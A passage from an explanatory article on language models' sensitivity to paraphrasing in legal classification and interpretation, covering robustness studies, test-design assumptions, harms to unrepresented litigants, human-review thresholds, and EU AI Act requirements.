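The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of about 30 people per scenario. With the best possible cut-off on its probabilities, GPT-4's answer to the basic question matched the majority answer in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

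### Twenty paraphrases or two thousand

Part of the debate is about how many paraphrases a fair test needs. The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel, who consider language models useful for finding ordinary meaning, used five contract scenarios and 20 machine-written paraphrases of each, according to Purushothama and colleagues. In 2025, Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each scenario and concluded that the models were unreliable.

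*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) draws a more favourable conclusion from Choi's own figures for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The verdict flipped on at most 1.8% of the paraphrases in one scenario, at most 3.0% in another, 2 to 9% in a third, and 28 to 52% and 31 to 47% in the other two. All five scenarios came from disputes hard enough to reach an appeal court, and the paper reports that people disagree with each other about such questions more than models do.

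GPT-4.1 was fairly stable on three of the five questions, and its instability on the other two may reflect real doubt about the answer. If a question is evenly balanced, the model should give a probability near 0.5, and almost any rewording can then change its answer. But someone who asks only once sees a "yes" or "no", with no sign that another wording would have produced the opposite.

Even a low flip rate leaves room for manipulation. A party who wants a particular answer could keep rewording the question until it appears, which critics call prompt shopping. If 3% of paraphrases flip the verdict, the chance that at least one of 20 random paraphrases does so is

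1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

By the same calculation, a test with 20 paraphrases would miss a 3% flip rate more than half the time. Choi's 2,000 paraphrases can measure such a rate precisely, but only for five scenarios, so they can't show how common unstable questions are. Purushothama and colleagues cover many more scenarios, with far fewer wordings of each. A better test would use many ordinary paraphrases of a large and varied set of scenarios, including easy ones.

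### Whether size solves the problem

Larger models make fewer mistakes overall, but they are not clearly less sensitive to wording. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on reworded questions, including those in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and changing the grammar lowered it by 1.6. The researchers conclude that robustness does not consistently improve with size.

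This conclusion depends on how one measures the drop in accuracy. A weak model has less accuracy to lose, because guessing among four options already gives 25%. The last column below divides each drop by the model's original accuracy minus 25 percentage points.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop with synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
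| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.6 | 10.2 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 17% |

In each pair, the larger or more capable model loses a smaller share. The improvement is modest, given that the largest Qwen model has nearly sixty times as many parameters as the smallest.

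Faulty synonyms may also hide some of the improvement. In the example Kostić and colleagues print, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "hierarchy of needs" to "ladder of necessities", a name nobody uses for the theory, although the rewriting model was instructed to keep specialist terms. If a sixth of the questions had become pure guesswork in this way, even a model that understood every accurate paraphrase would lose as much accuracy as the largest Qwen model did.

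In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses from paraphrasing. They used GPT-4o to reword the questions in six multiple-choice tests. A model and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the cases judged, across all types of change, kept the crucial information. The table gives the average loss, in points, from the most damaging change of each type.

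| Model | Paraphrase | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 |

All of these models except GPT-5 lost less than a point from paraphrasing, and the small Llama did as well as Claude Opus 4.5. Model size made more difference to how they handled the extra characters. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made some questions easier by paraphrasing them into more standard language. If so, the models would find a frightened tenant's wording harder than GPT-4o's.

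The researchers also calculate a brittleness score from the same θ as ParaNLU's consistency measure, the share of a question's wordings that a model gets right. With A for overall accuracy,

brittleness = E[θ(1 − θ)] / [A(1 − A)].

The score ranges from 0 (rewording never changes whether an answer is right) to 1 (the model gets the same share of wordings right for every question). For some models, changes to the prompt accounted for up to half of the variation. That figure includes the effects of typos and formatting. It is an upper limit because the researchers ran each prompt only once and couldn't subtract random variation.

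*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) subtracts the verdict changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated. The researchers gave models a written safety policy and asked whether each of 200 items was safe or unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 6.3% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning produced slightly fewer changes, so there was no sign that wording mattered. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 118 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe, so the model was not just ignoring the policy. The paper still rates the model "fragile", partly because it changed verdicts on clear-cut items, but repeating the original prompt might have produced just as many of those changes.

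This is the best evidence that newer models can follow an instruction's meaning when its wording changes, though it comes from a single model on a non-legal task. Purushothama and colleagues describe similar evidence from law, a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to different versions of similar insurance questions. Its answers still didn't match people's judgments well, so stability had improved more than agreement with ordinary readers.

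Large models with extensive training after pretraining seem less sensitive to neutral rewording than the small and lightly trained models in the insurance study. Pretraining on a lot of text isn't enough, since even the 70-billion-parameter Llama models were inconsistent in that study. The improvement also doesn't extend to slanted framing, which led GPT-5.4 to change most of its verdicts.

No published study seems to have tested large general-purpose models and fine-tuned legal classifiers on the same reworded legal texts, so it is hard to say which are less sensitive to wording. In the closest comparison, the experiment with eye-disease notes, a large model without task-specific training lost far less accuracy on paraphrases than a small fine-tuned model.

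Tests of legal rewording also lag behind the models. There seem to be no published results on reworded legal texts for the top three models on the *LegalBench* leaderboard as of 13 October 2026, which were Claude Fable 5 (88.56%), Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). Only 0.26 points separated first from third place, so a loss of half a point from rewording could change which model comes first.

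## What a rewording test shows about reliability in legal use

Suppose a company reports that rewording changed its classifier's label on only 2% of texts. That is a good result, but anyone who relies on the classifier because of it is also assuming five things:

1. The rewordings kept their correct labels.
2. They resemble the texts that users will submit.
3. The sample includes the cases in which an error would do serious harm.
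4. The classifier's stable answers are also right.
5. The people and procedures around the classifier catch most of the remaining errors.

If even one of these is false, the classifier could pass the test and still perform badly in use.

### Testing the five assumptions

If a paraphraser changes "must" to "may" in a lease and the classifier still labels the clause a "duty", the test counts that error as stability. Developers can check for this fairly cheaply by having lawyers label a random sample of 200 rewordings without seeing the originals. If none of the lawyers' labels differ from the original labels, the true share of rewordings that change the label is probably below 2%.

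It is harder to show that the rewordings resemble what users write. According to the notes on the issue-spotting task in *LegalBench*, people typically type a quick, informal description of their problem into an online form or describe it aloud on a hotline. A paraphraser's plain version of a judgment is tidier and more complete.

The choice of test texts can greatly affect a tool's measured error rate. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters that made things up on 33% of the questions in an academic study. The company replied that the error rate in its internal tests was 10%. Different questions may explain the gap, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how the company built its test.

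A classifier that fails on tidy plain English will probably fail on a hurried message too, so a failed rewording test should be taken seriously even if its texts don't exactly match users' messages. A pass still needs to be confirmed on real messages.

An average can also hide failures in the most dangerous cases. Guha and colleagues give the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 overall but only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, whose condition was untreated and life-threatening. A legal aid classifier might similarly handle thousands of debt questions well but fail on the few messages that indirectly mention violence at home.

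Some test sets contain only easy examples. According to Guha and colleagues, the company Paxton AI advertised an accuracy above 94% for a tool that classifies how later cases treat earlier ones. Its test set covered only explicit overruling, which even simple word-counting models can detect.

Developers can't list every harmful case in advance, but advice workers know which mistakes have hurt clients before. A test can include several rewordings of each of those cases without becoming much larger.

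A model can give the same wrong answer however a question is worded. In one consultation from DLawBench, a model asked thorough questions and stayed faithful to the client's account, but gave advice on the wrong legal basis. Zhang and colleagues explain that it treated a claim for a bonus as a matter of unpaid wages and job-change procedure. It should first have asked whether the client was entitled to the bonus, how much discretion the employer had and which company was the employer. Rewording the client's answers might not have exposed this mistake.

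The answer key may also be simpler than the law. *FramingQA* (2026), which measures whether the framing of a question changes a model's answer, defines hearsay as an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. The researchers deliberately left out the exceptions, so a model could be stable and accurate on that test but wrong about what a court would admit. Where experts have labelled the texts under the full law, the best figure to report is the share of texts that the classifier gets right in both wordings.

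Whether anyone catches the remaining errors depends on who uses the classifier. A lawyer who doubts an answer can look up the case. People without a lawyer may treat the answer as the best guidance available, according to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026). The paper cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, a US funder of legal aid, which found that low-income Americans got too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Some users have support from advice workers or court staff. An organisation can test how well its staff catch errors by planting known ones in the classifier's output and counting how many they correct.

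### Three uses compared

The assumptions matter to different degrees in different uses.

| | Sorting contract clauses for a lawyer | Routing requests at a legal aid service | Predicting outcomes for a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful error | a missed clause | an urgent request in the wrong queue | a wrong prediction that influences the judge |
| Who bears it | the lawyer's client | the person asking for help | the party who wrongly loses |
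| Who might catch it | the lawyer | intake staff | the judge, the other side or an appeal court |
| Most relevant rewording | formal paraphrases | real messages in several wordings | different accurate accounts of the same facts |
| Best measure | recall for each type of clause | misses in urgent categories, by type of user | share of cases in which any acceptable wording changes the outcome |

If a classifier wrongly flags a contract clause, the lawyer spends a minute reading it, but a clause the classifier misses may go unread. Other lawyers wrote most of these contracts, so a classifier that does poorly on everyday English could still be useful as long as it works on other formal wordings.

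When a legal aid service misroutes an applicant, the applicant bears nearly all the harm. Steenhuis warns that misdirected applicants may miss a deadline, experience physical abuse, or lose their housing or custody of their children while they wait for the right help. Overall accuracy gives a misrouted parking ticket the same weight as a misrouted eviction, so the service should measure accuracy separately for urgent categories.

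The service also needs a baseline, because staff make mistakes too. *Getting in the Door*, a 2024 study of legal aid intake, set out to compare language models' errors with those of human intake staff. It didn't focus on rewording, but the same comparison would be useful here. If staff also route 10% of messages differently after rewording, a classifier with a 10% flip rate is as consistent as current practice.

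Accuracy on past judgments is a poor guide to how well a classifier would predict outcomes for a court, because a prediction made before the decision has to rely on what the parties filed. A court also has less excuse than a contract lawyer for accepting a classifier whose answer occasionally changes when the text is reworded, because the court has to justify each decision to the person who lost.

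### The same average drop, different harm

Suppose a housing court wants a classifier to find urgent claims. It receives 10,000 such claims a year, 8,000 from lawyers and 2,000 from people without a lawyer, and is choosing between two classifiers, A and B. Each misses 200 more of them (2%) when it reads the claims in the filers' own words than when clerks have put them into standard wording. A's extra misses affect both groups at the same rate, while B's mainly affect people without a lawyer.

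Suppose also that lawyers notice and correct 95% of the misses in their cases, and people without a lawyer correct 30%.

| | A, lawyers | A, no lawyer | B, lawyers | B, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Extra misses | 160 | 40 | 20 | 180 |
| Drop in recall | 2 points | 2 points | 0.25 points | 9 points |
| Extra misses never corrected | 8 | 28 | 1 | 126 |

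Classifier A makes 36 extra misses that nobody corrects, and classifier B makes 127, about three and a half times as many. Of A's 36, 28 affect people without a lawyer, because these people are less likely to notice the mistake.

A test of ordinary size could easily miss the problem with B. If the court tested 500 urgent claims in the same proportions, only 100 would come from people without a lawyer. If rewording changed the result for 20% of those 100 claims, the test would miss the 9-point drop almost half the time. With 300 claims from people without a lawyer, the test could reliably detect a drop of about 7 points.

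The numbers are invented, but a gap in this direction is plausible. In ILSIC, models trained on court facts did worse on lay questions than models trained on lay questions, although wording was probably not the main reason.

### Like cases and favourable wording

Courts should treat like cases alike. Suppose two tenants bring the same claim on the same facts, but a classifier marks only one as urgent because one wrote "evicted" and the other wrote "kicked out". This is unequal treatment even if the classifier's average accuracy is high. The flip rate measures this inequality better than the accuracy drop does.

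Judges also respond to wording, and people with good lawyers have always had an advantage. But a judge can ask what a party meant and has to give reasons, which a higher court can review. A classifier also applies the same bias to every claim it reads, so a small bias against one way of writing can affect thousands of people.

Sensitivity to wording also lets a landlord's lawyer with access to the classifier do something like prompt shopping, trying 20 versions of a claim and filing the one with the most favourable label, while a tenant usually submits a single message. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman note in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence* that Judge Newsom himself listed manipulation by lawyers, judges and litigants among the drawbacks of using language models to interpret legal texts.

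Lawyers may choose wording that brings out a relevant fact, but wording should not change the label without giving the court a reason to change it. The court could keep the classifier secret to prevent this, but its errors would then be harder to challenge. A better defence is for the court to generate several rewordings of each claim and send the claim to a person if the labels differ. A party would then gain less from finding a synonym that changes the label, though the paraphraser's mistakes would cause some unnecessary reviews. Nielsen and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for judges who use language models, an interface that displays several answers side by side.

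### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Many systems act on confident predictions and send the rest to a person. This works if most errors come with low confidence, but rewording can also produce confident errors, as it did for one model on the overruling sentences. Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts:

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 900 | 800 |
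| Errors among them | 18 (2%) | 80 (10%) |
| Sent to a person | 100 | 200 |

Rewording doubles the reviewer's workload, yet it also more than quadruples the number of unreviewed errors. An office that chose its confidence threshold using formal text would expect a 2% error rate and get 10%.

The office should therefore choose the threshold using real messages and checked rewordings. It can also send a person all texts in urgent categories, regardless of confidence, and any text whose label changes under rewording. Outside the urgent categories, some wrong labels will have high confidence and stay the same under rewording, so staff also need to check a random sample of the confident predictions. The sample will miss most of these errors, but it will show how common they are.

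The reviewer can make mistakes too. Nielsen and colleagues warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's thinking. In a laboratory experiment they cite, an arbitrary figure affected the sentences judges and students chose at least as much as precedent did. Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will turn to AI most in hard cases, where it may be most likely to fail. The cases sent for review are mostly hard ones by design, so reviewers should record their own answer before seeing the classifier's.

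Overriding the software does not always improve the result either. In another study that Nielsen and colleagues cite, only about 10% of judges outperformed a tool for predicting reoffending.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular case. Similar systems for arbitration and other out-of-court procedures also count if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest these classifications:

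| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Suggesting to a judge how the law applies to a case | high-risk |
| Sorting claims at a court by type | exempt, as a narrow procedural or preparatory task |
| Sorting claims and recommending whether they are admissible | high-risk |
| Sorting contract clauses for a party's lawyer | outside the justice category |
| Suggesting which adviser should assess a legal aid request | probably not high-risk |
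| Assessing eligibility for legal aid on behalf of a public authority | unclear |

Predicting outcomes for a judge would presumably be high-risk, since it involves applying the law to the facts. It is unclear whether the last row is high-risk. Assessing eligibility for essential public services is high-risk, but the Commission's list of such services is only illustrative and doesn't mention legal aid.

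Adding human review doesn't change a system's status, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

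These categories don't closely match who is likely to be harmed. A program that drafts small-claims judgments for a judge to check is high-risk, while one that sends a tenant facing eviction to the wrong adviser may not be.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, quotes a related rule that instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the developer tested, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. Neither rule mentions rewording, but a company that knows its classifier does worse on plain English would find it hard to justify leaving this out of the instructions.

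These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as the administration of justice. Systems already on the market or in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Most of the technical standards are also unfinished. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of those planned for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note. According to DIN, the German standards institute, work on the robustness part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* began only on 4 August 2026. A rewording test would fit naturally in a draft standard on evaluating the accuracy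 of language-processing systems, which DIN (2026) opened for comment until 4 November.

Under 2025 amendments to EU law on out-of-court consumer disputes, the parties have a right to know when a dispute body uses automated means in its decision-making, and can ask for a human review of the outcome.

Guha and colleagues, who write mainly about the United States, find that few rules apply directly to legal AI products. Most emerging regulation covers the lawyers and institutions that use them, so companies largely decide what to test and publish. Bar associations and state supreme courts regulate legal practice and could ask for rewording tests, but Guha and colleagues think these bodies lack the technical expertise to run them. A court or law firm could still refuse to buy a classifier unless the company provides results on reworded text, broken down by type of user.
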